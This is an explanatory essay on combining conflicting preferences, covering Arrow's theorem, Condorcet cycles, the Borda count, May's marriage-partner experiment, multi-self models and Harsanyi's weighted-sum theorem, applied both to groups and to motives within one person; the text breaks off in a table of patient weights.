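# Combining conflicting preferences, between people and within one person

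## Preferences, utilities and the two kinds of conflict

Preference aggregation means combining several evaluations of the same options into one ranking or choice. It is the central subject of social choice theory, the study of collective decision procedures. Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda founded the field in eighteenth-century France, and the American economist Kenneth Arrow gave it its modern form in 1951, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* recounts. The evaluations usually belong to different people, such as voters or committee members, but they can also belong to one person whose desires, tastes and principles conflict. Plato compared a divided mind to a divided city, and the same encyclopedia's *Preferences* (2006) links his analogy to economists who now apply voting theory to a single person.

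Two examples show how similar the two kinds of conflict are. Ana, Ben and Chloe want to spend Friday evening together, and they can go to a club, a film or a late-opening museum. Dana is on her own that evening. She craves a few hours of scrolling on her phone, knows from experience that she would enjoy a concert more, and thinks she ought to visit her sick aunt.

| Who or what ranks | First | Second | Third |
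|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | club | film | museum |
| Ben | film | museum | club |
| Chloe | museum | film | club |
| Dana's craving | phone | concert | aunt |
| Dana's expected enjoyment | concert | aunt | phone |
| Dana's sense of duty | aunt | concert | phone |

Replacing "club" with "phone", "film" with "concert" and "museum" with "aunt" turns the upper half of the table into the lower half. A voting rule that takes only these rankings as its input must therefore treat the two cases alike, though it is much less clear that they should be treated alike.

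### Orderings, profiles and rules

Each row of the table is a preference ordering, a ranking of options from better to worse by one person or one motive. A motive here is any part of a person that ranks options: a desire, a criterion, a value, or a temporary self, such as Dana tonight as opposed to Dana tomorrow morning. A motive's ranking records which option would win if that motive alone settled the matter, without implying that the motive literally holds views.

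Theorists normally require an ordering to be complete, so that for any two options it either puts one above the other or ties them. They also require it to be transitive, so that if film is at least as good as museum, and museum at least as good as club, then film is at least as good as club. People's preferences may not meet either requirement. Someone who has to choose between the death of two acquaintances and the death of one friend may be unable to rank the two outcomes at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a row of 1,000 cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. The drinker cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups and so is indifferent between them, yet she clearly prefers the first cup to the last, which violates transitivity. The usual defence of transitivity is that a ranking that runs in a circle has no best option, and so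 gives no guidance to someone who has to choose.

A profile is the list of all the orderings to be combined. An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns every possible profile into one overall ranking or choice, including profiles with rankings that nobody in the group holds. Majority voting between pairs is one such rule. Ben and Chloe prefer the film to the club, Ana and Ben prefer the film to the museum, and Ben and Chloe prefer the museum to the club, so the friends' overall ranking is film, museum, club. The same method ranks Dana's options concert, aunt, phone.

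Suppose the three friends vote on just two options and a tie is a permitted result. They can cast their votes in eight ways, and each can lead to any of three results, so there are 3⁸, or 6,561, possible rules. One of them simply copies Ana's vote. A rule that counts Ana's vote three times is the same rule, since her three votes always outweigh the other two. Social choice theorists narrow the field by writing down conditions that a good rule should meet and working out which rules meet them all. Arrow's theorem famously shows that no rule meets all of Arrow's conditions when there are three or more options.

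### Two kinds of number

A utility is a number attached to an option, with higher numbers for preferred options. The utility is ordinal if only the order of the numbers matters. The numbers 3, 2, 1 and 1000, 2, 1 then represent Ana's ranking equally well. With cardinal utility, the sizes of the differences matter too, as they do with temperature, where the step from 41 to 43 degrees is as large as the step from 27 to 29.

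Economists once thought of utility as a quantity of pleasure and preference as a consequence of it. Vilfredo Pareto argued in 1909 that nobody could measure that quantity accurately and that social scientists should use only the order of people's preferences. In the 1930s John Hicks and R. G. D. Allen went further and proposed dropping cardinal utility. But an ordering leaves out how much anyone cares. Here is what the friends' evening might look like with cardinal numbers.

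| | Club | Film | Museum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Chloe | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| Sum | 10 | 23 | 15 |

The film has the largest sum. Multiplying all of Ana's numbers by ten gives her 100, 60 and 0. Her ranking stays the same, and the step from film to club is still two-thirds of the step from museum to film. But the sums are now 100 for the club, 77 for the film and 15 for the museum, so the club wins, as it would with any factor above 4.25. The majority count doesn't change because it depends only on the rankings.

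Ruling out such a manoeuvre requires an interpersonal comparison, a judgement that one person gains more than another. In Dana's case the corresponding judgement is an inter-motive comparison, for instance that the pleasure of the concert outweighs the neglect of the aunt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on social choice distinguishes two kinds of comparison that are easily confused. A unit comparison is between how much two people gain from a change of option, while a level comparison is between how well off they are under some option.

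Comparing sums of utilities requires only that the units be comparable between people. Subtracting 8 from each of Ana's original numbers lowers every sum by 8, so the film still leads. But the subtraction can change the result under a rule that chooses the option with the highest minimum. With the original numbers, that option is the film, where the lowest figure is Ana's 6, compared with 0 for each of the other two options. After the subtraction, Ana's numbers are 2, −2 and −8. The film's lowest figure falls to −2 while the club's stays at 0, so the rule now favors the club. This kind of rule therefore requires that levels of utility, too, be comparable between people.

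Arrow allowed neither sort. In his view, "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". That position is easier to defend for a ballot, which collects little beyond rankings, than for a planner who must judge which policy leaves people better off. Amartya Sen argued against him that such a planner may need more information than rankings contain.

### Where cardinal numbers come from

Even if pleasure cannot be measured, Ana's choices between risky options can show that her film is worth 6 and not 2. Frank Ramsey found a way to do this in 1926, and von Neumann and Morgenstern published a simpler version in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). Suppose Ana can choose between the film for certain and a lottery that gives her the club with probability p and the museum otherwise. She takes the lottery if p is close to 1 and the film if p is close to 0. If she finds the two equally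 good at p = 0.6, and we set the museum at 0 and the club at 10, the film must be worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Expected utility theory starts from assumptions about preferences over lotteries and derives the utility function from them, as EconPort's university handbook page *Von Neumann-Morganstern Expected Utility Theory* explains. The textbook version has four assumptions. The first two are that a person's preferences over lotteries are complete and transitive. The third is that if she ranks one lottery above a second and the second above a third, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good to her as the middle one. The fourth is that if she prefers one lottery to another, she still prefers it after both are mixed, in the same proportion, with any third lottery. A person who meets these conditions chooses as if she attached a number to each outcome, weighted it by its probability,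 and took the lottery with the highest total. A lottery's total is its expected utility.

The lottery method fixes Ana's utility scale only up to a linear transformation, so its zero and unit are arbitrary. Her museum, film and club could equally be scored 50, 110 and 150. The method therefore determines the relative sizes of the gaps between her options, but not the factor of ten that decided the evening in her favour. The numbers summarise her preferences, whatever those rest on, and do not measure pleasure.

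Dana's case raises a further difficulty because we can offer a lottery to a person, such as Ana, but not to a single motive, such as Dana's craving. Only Dana can answer, and her answer mixes all three motives. She can try to imagine her answer for one motive at a time ("considering only how much I would enjoy it"), but no choice she makes will confirm that answer.

### What people do and what they should do

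The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* distinguishes two uses of expected utility. Classical economics often treats it as a descriptive theory of how people do decide, while philosophers mostly discuss it as a normative theory of how they should. An experiment in which people break the rule is evidence against the descriptive theory, but not against the normative one unless someone shows that the people had good reason to break it. A companion entry on rival theories (2022) calls expected utility the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality but lists four serious challenges. The challenge most relevant to conflict within one person comes from incommensurable goods, which share no common measure.

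The distinction between description and recommendation also applies to aggregation. Saying that the friends will end up at the club because Ana has the car is a description, while saying that they should see the film is a recommendation and needs an argument. Researchers can also study opinions about fairness descriptively. In an experiment by the economist Sandro Ambuehl and a co-author, subjects revealed how they thought a group should combine its members' rankings. Few followed the majority, and most applied rules that give extra weight to compromise options. Both approaches favour the film for the three friends, since it beats each rival by a majority and is nobody's last choice. When the approaches favour different options, the experiment is evidence about what people would accept, but it does not show that they are right.

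The distinction is easier to miss within one person. Kavka (1991), in *Is Individual Choice Less Problematic than Collective Choice?*, describes the common assumption that an individual's choices accurately reflect her underlying preferences or values. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson had gone further, proposing to define preference through choice. If Dana spends the evening on her phone, then by that definition she preferred the phone, and the data don't record her conflict. Yet she may say at midnight that she neither enjoyed the evening nor approves of it. Wanting (being moved to seek a thing), liking (enjoying it when it comes) and approving (endorsing it on reflection) are different states, and there is experimental evidence that the first two can occur separately.

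### Three questions for any method

Any proposal for settling such conflicts has to specify what its inputs are, whether they can be compared, and why its output has authority.

The inputs may be rankings, cardinal utilities or sums of money, and somebody must decide whose or which ones count. Arrow's framework takes one ordering from each person. But Ben may be as divided as Dana, in which case his row in the table already results from an earlier aggregation. In *Intradimensional Single-Peakedness and the Multidimensional Arrow Problem*, List drops the assumption of a single ordering per person and finds that the impossibility returns, and that one dimension of evaluation, as well as one person, may dictate the result. Some psychologists doubt that a person has separate motives to collect. They hold that people construct an overall preference when someone asks for it, and that the reasons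 they list are often rationalisations.

There may be no rate of exchange between Dana's craving and her sense of duty for her to discover, even though she can attend to both together, which nobody can do with Ana's and Ben's feelings. Robert Nozick, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, held that reasons come without weights and that a person assigns the weights in the course of deciding. If he was right, Dana could not supply her weights to a method that requires them beforehand, because they would not exist yet.

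Authority is the hardest of the three. A group can appeal to consent, or to a procedure that treats its members equally, but neither appeal works well within one person. Mitrouchev and Buonomo (2023), in *Identity, ethics and behavioural welfare economics*, imagine a life as a series of 100 temporary selves who disagree about two options, and ask which selves should prevail. Majority rule could let 51 short-sighted selves overrule 49 far-sighted ones, which makes its verdict questionable. Giving extra weight to the reflective selves avoids that result, but someone must then identify them, and people differ about which period of their lives makes the best sense to them. Economists commonly side with the far-sighted planner. Mitrouchev and Buonomo regard the simple rules as arbitrary, and their examples support this view.

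### Separate persons and uncounted motives

People are separate from one another, and each can be wronged. A visit to the dentist hurts now but spares the same person worse pain later. Utilitarians weigh harms in the same way across different people, and accept a harm to one person if it prevents a greater harm to others. John Rawls objected that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons" (quoted in *The Separateness of Persons Objection*). *Sacrifice and separate persons* (2005) includes R. M. Hare's answer that giving equal weight to everyone's interests means having equal concern for everyone, and that this ignores nobody.

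Hare answers the charge that utilitarians overlook people, but his answer does less for the person who loses, since Ben's gain does not compensate Ana. Everyone agrees that people are in some sense distinct. The dispute, as *The Separateness of Persons and Liberal Theory* makes clear, is over how much moral weight that fact carries. Rawls and Nozick both gave it a great deal, and built very different political theories on it. If the friends outvote Ana every Friday, she has a complaint against them, whereas if Dana's craving loses every Friday, she may miss something but has not treated another person unfairly.

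The other difference is that there are three votes because there are three friends, while nothing comparable fixes the number of Dana's motives. Gaertner (2018), in *Kenneth Arrow’s impossibility theorem stretching to other fields*, reviews work by engineers and philosophers of science who treat criteria as voters. He discusses the observation that voters count equally while criteria seldom do, and suggests counting an important criterion more than once or, better, adding a closely related one.

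That remedy works only if someone already knows how important each criterion is. Dana's majority ranking put the concert above the aunt by two motives to one. If her sense of duty is described as two motives, loyalty and kindness, each with the same ranking that duty had, the vote is tied at two each. If gratitude is added as a third, the aunt wins by three to two, though Dana's feelings haven't changed.

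## Choosing a spouse by three criteria: majority cycles and Arrow's theorem

A majority count gave both the three friends and Dana a clear ranking, but it does not always do so. In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (1954), the mathematician Kenneth May described an experiment in which 62 college students chose between three hypothetical marriage partners, x, y and z, who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth. He made each partner first on one criterion, second on another and last on the third.

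| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | x | y | z |
| Looks | y | z | x |
| Wealth | z | x | y |

May offered each student two partners at a time, on separate occasions. The student had to pick one, even if the two seemed equally good. Seventeen of the 62 students (27 per cent) picked x over y, y over z, and z over x. May attributed this to their choosing whichever partner was better on two of the three criteria. By that method, x beats y on intelligence and wealth, y beats z on intelligence and looks, and z beats x on looks and wealth.

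The figure of 27 per cent is close to what chance would produce. Three forced choices can come out in eight ways, two of them circular, so students who tossed a coin for each choice would produce circles a quarter of the time. But all 17 of May's circles ran in the direction his explanation predicts, whereas about half of the coin-tossers' circles would run the other way (y over x, z over y, x over z).

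No utility function can represent such choices, because x would need a higher number than y, y a higher number than z, and z a higher number than x. May concluded that utility theory, ordinal or cardinal, fails for many economic decisions, and that economists should ask when preferences are intransitive rather than whether they are.

### Condorcet's paradox

If the three rows of the table are voters instead of criteria, then x beats y, y beats z, and z beats x, each by two votes to one. This is a majority cycle, a paradox Condorcet published in 1785. Each voter has a consistent ranking, but the group has no best option, because whichever one it picks, a majority prefers another.

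Whoever sets the order of the votes can then decide the result, because the option left out of the first vote always wins. If the committee first compares x with y and then puts the winner against z, it chooses z. Starting with y and z leads to x, and starting with z and x leads to y. Similarly, a student who chooses by counting criteria, and who meets x and y this year and z the next, will marry z only because z came last.

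Cycles are fairly rare with so few voters. Three voters who each pick one of the six possible strict rankings can produce 216 profiles. Of these, 12, or one in 18, contain a majority cycle, including the profile formed by the rankings of May's partners.

### Arrow's theorem

Condorcet, Borda and their successors studied the properties of particular voting procedures, whereas Arrow started from the properties and asked which procedures have them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains. In their modern form, these properties are five conditions, in which "party" means a person or a motive.

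| Condition | What it requires of an aggregation rule |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule gives a result for every profile of complete and transitive orderings, including orderings with ties. |
| Overall ordering | The result is always a complete and transitive ordering, perhaps with ties. |
| Pareto condition | If every party strictly prefers x to y, the overall ranking puts x strictly above y. |
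| Non-dictatorship | No party is such that, for every pair of options and in every profile, its strict preference is also the overall one. |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | If every party ranks x against y the same way in two profiles, the overall ranking of x against y is the same in both. |

Arrow proved that if there are more than two options and a finite number of parties, no aggregation rule meets all five conditions. Majority voting fails only the overall ordering condition, and copying one party's ranking fails only non-dictatorship. The unrestricted domain condition is demanding. Three options allow 13 different orderings, counting ties, so the rule must handle all 2,197 profiles that three parties can produce.

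One proof of the theorem uses decisive groups. A group is decisive for x over y if the overall ranking puts x above y whenever all its members do, whatever everyone else prefers. By the Pareto condition, the group of all parties is decisive for every pair. The proof then shows that every decisive group with more than one member contains a smaller decisive group.

Suppose that in some profile a group prefers x to y, everyone else prefers y to x, and the overall ranking puts x above y. Then the group is decisive for every pair. To see why, take a third option z and a profile in which the group's members rank x above y and y above z, while everyone else ranks y above both x and z. By independence, x comes above y overall, since everyone ranks those two as before. By the Pareto condition, y comes above z, so by transitivity x comes above z. We have assumed nothing about how the outsiders rank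 x against z, and by independence no other rankings affect that comparison. So the overall ranking puts x above z whenever the group's members all do. Similar arguments extend this result to every other pair.

We can split any decisive group with at least two members into two parts, A and B. Call everyone else C. Let A rank the options x, y, z, let B rank them y, z, x, and let C rank them z, x, y, which is Condorcet's profile again. A and B both prefer y to z, and together they are decisive, so y comes above z overall. We next compare x and y.

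- If y comes above x overall, B has prevailed alone, because A and C both prefer x to y. By the preliminary step, B is decisive for every pair.
- If y does not come above x, then x is at least as good as y, and y is above z, so x is above z. Here A has prevailed alone, because B and C both prefer z to x, and A is decisive for every pair.

Either way, a smaller group is decisive. With a finite number of parties, repeated splitting must end with a single decisive party, the dictator.

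This proof relies mainly on Condorcet's profile. Livson and Prokopenko (2025) prove in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* that if we keep Arrow's other conditions and drop only transitivity, some profile will produce a cycle that runs through every available option, so no part of an overall ranking remains.

### Ways out

A milder relaxation keeps strict preference transitive and allows only ties to be intransitive. Allan Gibbard showed in 1969 that every such rule that meets Arrow's other conditions creates an oligarchy. The overall ranking follows the oligarchs when they all agree, and any one of them can block a ranking by opposing it. If Dana's craving, enjoyment and duty formed such an oligarchy, all three options would tie, because her motives disagree about every pair.

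Restricting the profiles is more promising. The friends' options can be placed in a row in the order club, film, museum. Ana's favourite is at one end, Chloe's is at the other and Ben's is in the middle, and each friend likes the options less and less moving away from their favourite in either direction. Such rankings are called single-peaked. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that if the number of voters is odd and all their rankings are single-peaked along the same row, majority voting between pairs always yields an ordering. The top option is the favourite of the median voter, the one with equally many favourites on either side. Here that is Ben, so the friends see the film.

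With an even number of voters, majority rule can still fail to produce a consistent ordering, even if every ranking is single-peaked. Suppose one voter ranks the options C, A, B and another ranks them B, C, A. Both rankings are single-peaked along the row B, C, A. The voters tie on A against B and on B against C, so a consistent ordering would also have A and C tied, but both voters prefer C to A. Hervé Moulin solved this by adding a "phantom" voter with a fixed single-peaked ranking, which makes the number of voters odd.

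May's three partners can't be arranged in a row that makes the rankings single-peaked. If they could, the partner in the middle would never come last, but each partner comes last on some criterion. Voters tend to have single-peaked rankings when they all care about one feature of the options, such as cost or a candidate's place between left and right, and simply want different amounts of it. Intelligence, looks and wealth are three different features, so there is no similar reason to expect single-peaked rankings from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites some evidence that discussion can bring a group's rankings closer to a common structure. Further thought might lead a student to give wealth less weight, but it won't change how the partners rank on wealth.

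Other restrictions on the rankings also work. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) applies such restrictions to benchmarks that compare systems on several performance measures, treating each measure as a voter. As in May's case, someone has to check whether the actual rankings satisfy the restriction.

The Borda count accepts every profile and always returns an ordering, but it violates independence. With three options, each ranking gives three points to its first choice, two to its second and one to its last. In May's table every partner scores 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, so all three tie. Now suppose x loses enough money to become less wealthy than y.

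| | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| y | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| z | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

Partner y now beats z, although neither has changed and every criterion ranks y against z as it did before. This violates independence. Partner z is still as much richer than y as before, and the student could find out by how much by comparing their incomes. The Borda count instead uses the number of options between z and y as a rough measure of that difference, so z's lead in wealth counted for two points when x stood between them and counts for one now.

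Borda's method also rewards dishonest voters. Suppose one voter ranks four candidates A, B, C, D and two others rank them B, A, C, D, with four points for first place down to one for last. B wins by 11 points to 10. If the first voter dishonestly ranks B last, B's score falls to 9 and A wins. Borda reportedly replied that his scheme was meant for honest people.

A last way to avoid Arrow's impossibility result is to collect more information than rankings provide. Utilities that can be compared between the parties would be enough and, more surprisingly, so would grades. If each voter grades every option as excellent, good, acceptable or poor, and the rule ranks options by their median grade, it can satisfy all of Arrow's conditions, restated for grades, when the number of voters is odd. Arrow acknowledged in a 2012 interview that his theorem does not cover this kind of voting. But the method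 requires voters to share an understanding of the grades, and a similar impossibility result holds if their standards for "good" may differ widely. A student who grades May's partners does all the grading herself, but she must still decide whether good looks and a good income deserve the same grade.

### From citizens to motives

Arrow was writing about citizens, but May soon reinterpreted the theorem as a reason to expect intransitive choices from one person whose criteria conflict. In 1986 Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause applied it to "the individual decision taker" in an essay whose title comes from the complaint of Goethe's Faust that he has two souls in his breast. The theorem holds even for two parties if they have at least three options. Kavka also questioned the idea that individual choice is the easy case. However, how worrying the theorem is depends on how reasonable its conditions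 are, and the arguments for those conditions change when the parties are motives.

Arrow wanted unrestricted domain because the people who choose a voting rule do not know beforehand what voters will prefer. The philosopher Susan Hurley objected that a criterion, unlike a voter, can rank a given set of options in only one way and cannot "change its mind". Once May has described the partners, their order by wealth is fixed. A student who must choose among these three faces only one profile and has little reason to want a rule that also covers the other 2,196.

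Later theorists proved impossibility theorems for a single profile by replacing independence with a condition called neutrality. It requires the overall ranking to treat two pairs of options alike whenever the same people or criteria favor the corresponding option in each pair. The student could reasonably reject this condition, because it would make her trade intelligence against wealth in the same way whether the poorer partner was comfortable or starving.

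Hurley's argument works less well for motives that are not criteria. Dana's craving for her phone may fade within the hour, which would change how it ranks the same three evenings. Binder (2014) adds in *Plural identities and preference formation* that a procedure for forming preferences should work for different people, who have different motives. Unrestricted domain is therefore hard to justify for a fixed list of criteria, but much of the case for it still holds for shifting desires.

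The demand for an overall ordering is stronger for one person than for a group. The economist James Buchanan complained in 1954 that Arrow had transferred a property of individual choice to groups, although a group has no single mind that could be inconsistent. This complaint doesn't apply to May's case, where the chooser is an individual. Arrow later defended the demand by arguing that a choice should not depend on the path that leads to it. That argument is also stronger here, because a committee can at least agree on the order of its votes, while nobody arranges the order in which a student meets possible spouses.

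Arrow thought the Pareto condition beyond debate "except perhaps on a philosophy of systematically denying people whatever they want". That defence doesn't apply to motives, because Dana doesn't deny anyone what they want when she overrules three motives that agree. For motives, the condition must rest instead on a complete list of criteria. A partner who is better on intelligence, looks and wealth is better overall if those are all that matters in a spouse, but not necessarily if the student has left out kindness.

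Non-dictatorship is a much less compelling condition when the criteria all belong to one person. Someone who always follows duty, and considers enjoyment only to break ties, makes duty a dictator in Arrow's sense, but this denies no one a vote. The rule may still be a mistake, because it lets a trivial gain in duty outweigh a huge loss on every other criterion. But to judge that, we need to know how large the gains and losses are, which Arrow's rankings leave out.

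Independence is also harder to defend within one person. The best practical argument for it is that voting rules which violate it encourage strategic voting, but a person's motives can't vote strategically. People do rationalise, however. A student who has fallen for x may persuade herself that y is plain, which would improve x's chances under the Borda count. Arrow's other argument was that nobody can observe preferences about unavailable options. But independence also excludes preferences about available options, such as those about x when we rank y against z, and the student knows all of these.

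*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) offers an account of how people choose without combining utilities. It proposes that a person behaves as if she asked what kind of situation she is in, what kind of person she is, and what such a person does in such a situation. Her choices need not be transitive or independent of irrelevant alternatives, and they can change with the way someone frames the question. Dana may spend the evening on her phone if she thinks of herself as a tired employee, and visit her aunt if a family photograph reminds her that she is a niece. That would put her outside Arrow's framework, because an aggregation rule must return the same result whenever the profile is the same. The account is plausible as a description, but it gives her no reason to think that the choice she made after seeing the photograph was better.

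Of the five conditions, then, only the demand for an ordering is stronger for one person than for an electorate, so a person can escape Arrow's theorem more easily. Binder shows that this escape is not automatic. She models a person as having several identities, such as parent and musician, each of which may leave some pairs of options unranked. She requires that, for every pair, some identity's preference decide the overall preference when no other identity ranks the pair. She also requires that an overall preference remain when identities that had not ranked the pair come to share it, provided that no identity stops supporting it or starts opposing it. With at least two identities, three options and an unrestricted domain, she proves that the overall preference can be transitive only if one identity dictates all of it, including which pairs are left unranked.

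If a person adopts any preference she has under one identity when she has none under the others, her combined preferences can form a cycle, even though her identities never conflict. For example, a parent and musician is comparing four jobs. As a parent, she prefers the first job to the second and the third to the fourth. As a musician, she prefers the second to the third and the fourth to the first. She has no other preferences under either identity. Combined, her preferences rank the first job above the second, the second above the third, the third above the fourth, and the fourth above the first.

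Binder's solution is to allow only profiles in which, whenever one identity ranks x above y and the same or another identity ranks y above z, some identity ranks x above z. Under this restriction, a rule that ranks x above y if at least one identity does so and none ranks y above x gives transitive results without a dictator. May's table meets the restriction because each partner beats each of the others on at least one criterion. But this also means that the criteria conflict on every pair, so the rule ranks no partner above another and doesn't help the student choose.

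### Do people really choose in circles?

These arguments matter less if people's preferences do not run in circles. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) argues that the evidence for such preferences is weak. In its example, a doctoral student meets his adviser on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays, and always offers her a choice of two places. Out of 30 choices between each pair, she picks the alumni centre over the library 20 times, the library over the coffee shop 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre 20 times. These totals make her seem irrational, but she always picks the place nearer to her last class, which is in a different building each day. Her ranking is transitive every time, and the circle appears only when the student adds up her choices, as in Condorcet's paradox with the days of the week as voters.

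The same could be true of May's students. Suppose that a student has just one criterion in mind each time she chooses, and that each of the three is equally likely. She then picks x over y, y over z, and z over x, each with probability 2/3. The chance that she completes May's circle is 8/27, about 30 per cent, and the chance that she completes the reverse circle is 1/27. May found that 27 per cent of his students completed the first circle and none completed the reverse. His main result therefore fits students who never held a circular preference at any moment as well as it fits students who counted criteria.

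If a person's choices come from a changing mixture of strict rankings, the probability that she picks x over y, plus the probability that she picks y over z, minus the probability that she picks x over z, cannot exceed 1. The adviser's figures give 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3, which is exactly 1. Regenwetter and colleagues used this test on 107 data sets that pooled the choices of many participants, some of them from May's study. Twelve fell outside the permitted range, four of them by a statistically significant margin, which is about as many as chance would produce. They also reanalysed a famous 1969 experiment by the psychologist Amos Tversky, who had selected eight of 18 volunteers because they seemed prone to choosing in circles. One of the eight violated the limits significantly. In their own experiment, 18 unselected students each chose 20 times between every pair of gambles in each of three sets,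 and one student violated the limits, in two of the sets.

This is strong evidence against the usual reading of such experiments, though it does not prove that everyone's preferences are transitive. Simulations suggested that the test would detect about three-quarters of violations, and a mixture of circular preferences might fit the same data. The result also does not remove the conflict within a person. The adviser's classes are a harmless reason for her rankings to vary, but a student who sometimes prefers a clever husband and sometimes a rich one still has to choose between them.

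*Transitive mate preferences* (Wang, He and He, 2021) also examined how people choose partners. Participants chose repeatedly between pairs of potential partners, for short and for long relationships. Circular preferences were rare, and models with transitive preferences explained the choices better than models that allow intransitive ones. This conflicts with May's result less than it seems to, because May had designed his trio to produce a circle. If three criteria rank three partners independently of one another, even a person who always prefers the partner who is better on more criteria will have circular preferences for only one trio in 18. Still, the 2021 result suggests that trios like May's are not a common problem when people choose partners.

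Other researchers have kept looking for circles in choices between gambles. *Risky decision making* agrees that the earlier evidence was "not decisive". Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries around a paradox that resembles Condorcet's. Suppose lottery A pays 2, 4 or 9 dollars, B pays 1, 6 or 8, and C pays 3, 5 or 7, all with equal chances. A pays more than B in five of the nine possible combinations, and the same is true of B over C and C over A. Someone who always takes the lottery that is likelier to pay more will therefore choose in a circle, even if their mood doesn't change between choices. Butler and Pogrebna considered explanations based on random but transitive preferences and still concluded that people can be predictably intransitive. If they are right, circles do occur when the options are designed to produce them, as May's were.

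### How many selves?

Another doubt is whether any choices could refute a theory of conflicting motives. Ambrus and Rozen (2008), in *Revealed Conflicting Preferences*, studied models in which a person has several selves, each with its own utility function, and a fixed method combines them into a choice. They showed that for a wide class of such methods, a finite number of selves can account for any pattern of choices. Ambrus and Rozen (2015), in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, concluded that even a researcher who knows exactly how the selves combine can typically derive no testable prediction without a limit on the number of selves.

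The number of selves needed grows in proportion to the number of inconsistencies in the person's choices. An inconsistency is when removing an option she had not chosen changes her choice. (Economists also call this a violation of independence of irrelevant alternatives, but it concerns one person's choices from different menus, whereas Arrow's condition concerns different profiles.) Suppose one of May's 17 students had faced all three partners at once and picked x. If y is then removed, she switches to z, which is one inconsistency. She would have had one whichever partner she picked. *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models*, a working paper by Ambrus and Rozen (2012), shows that, under an additional assumption about the method of combination, at most five selves are generally enough for each inconsistency. Someone with ten inconsistencies may thus need 50 selves, and a theory with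 that many explains very little.

May's explanation avoids this problem. He named three criteria in advance and fixed how each ranked the partners, which together predicted a cycle in one particular direction. The students' choices could have proved him wrong. A researcher who infers the motives from the choices afterwards makes no prediction that those choices could contradict. Ambrus and Rozen therefore call for reliable information about the number of selves. For a single person, that information has to come from something other than the choices being explained, such as what she says about her reasons before she chooses. May's students might still have cared about something he never asked about.

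## One treatment for two patients: weighted sums of utility

Arrow's theorem concerns rules that use only rankings. A rule that uses cardinal utilities can instead add them up, as utilitarians since Jeremy Bentham have recommended. Bentham and John Stuart Mill gave almost no argument for adding utilities rather than combining them in some other way, but the economist John Harsanyi gave one in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955).

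Suppose Eva and Frank have the same disease, and their hospital has a single course of the only drug for it. The whole course would cure one of them, and half a course each would give both a partial recovery. Gina, who loves playing the piano and running, faces a similar choice on her own. A disease is damaging the nerves in her hand and leg, and one course of a drug can fully save either one or partly save both.

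### Harsanyi's theorem

In its usual modern form, Harsanyi's theorem has three assumptions. Each person's ranking of lotteries satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory. So does the overall ranking, which for Eva and Frank we can take to be their doctor's. Finally, the overall ranking meets a strengthened Pareto condition: if one option is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. From these assumptions it follows that overall utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities, with positive weights:

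overall utility = (Eva's weight × Eva's utility) + (Frank's weight × Frank's utility)

The proof needs a utility scale for each patient, with no recovery at 0 and a cure at 1. Suppose Eva finds a partial recovery just as good as a 60 per cent chance of a cure and a 40 per cent chance of no recovery, while for Frank the chance of a cure would have to be 80 per cent. A partial recovery then has a utility of 0.6 for Eva and 0.8 for Frank. On the doctor's overall scale, the utility is 0 if neither patient recovers and 1 if both are cured. Curing only Eva has overall utility w, and curing only Frank has overall utility v. We want to find x, the overall utility of a partial recovery for both.

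In *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) solve this kind of problem, with fruit in place of medicine, by comparing two lotteries on a fair coin.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Same fate | both partly recover | neither recovers |
| Opposite fates | only Eva partly recovers | only Frank partly recovers |

Each patient has a 50 per cent chance of a partial recovery in both lotteries. The lotteries are therefore equally good for Eva and equally good for Frank, and by the Pareto condition they are equally good overall.

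The same-fate lottery has an overall expected utility of x/2. Eva finds a partial recovery for herself alone as good as a 60 per cent chance of a cure for herself alone. Frank stays ill either way, so by the Pareto condition these two options are equally good overall. A partial recovery for Eva alone is therefore worth 0.6w, and by the same reasoning one for Frank alone is worth 0.8v. This makes the opposite-fates lottery worth (0.6w + 0.8v)/2. Since the same-fate and opposite-fates lotteries are equally good, x = 0.6w + 0.8v, a weighted sum of the patients' utilities.

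The Pareto condition lets us replace benefits that two people receive together with benefits that each of them has some chance of receiving alone. Under expected utility theory, we weight each of those benefits by its probability and add the results, which is why the two people's utilities are combined as a sum.

Coulhon and Mongin (1989) considered Harsanyi's own proof faulty and offered an alternative. *More on Harsanyi's utilitarian cardinal welfare theorem* (1985) gives a geometric proof that avoids some of Harsanyi's unstated assumptions. Like Harsanyi's, it needs only a weaker Pareto condition, under which society must be indifferent whenever all its members are. That condition alone allows the sum to give someone a zero or negative weight.

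### Where the weights come from

The theorem does not specify the values of w and v. The same reasoning, applied to full recoveries, shows that they must add up to 1, but the doctor's decision depends on how she divides that total between the patients.

| Eva's weight (w) | Frank's weight (v) | Cure Eva | Cure Frank | Half a course each | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.70 | half each |
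| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.64 | cure Eva |
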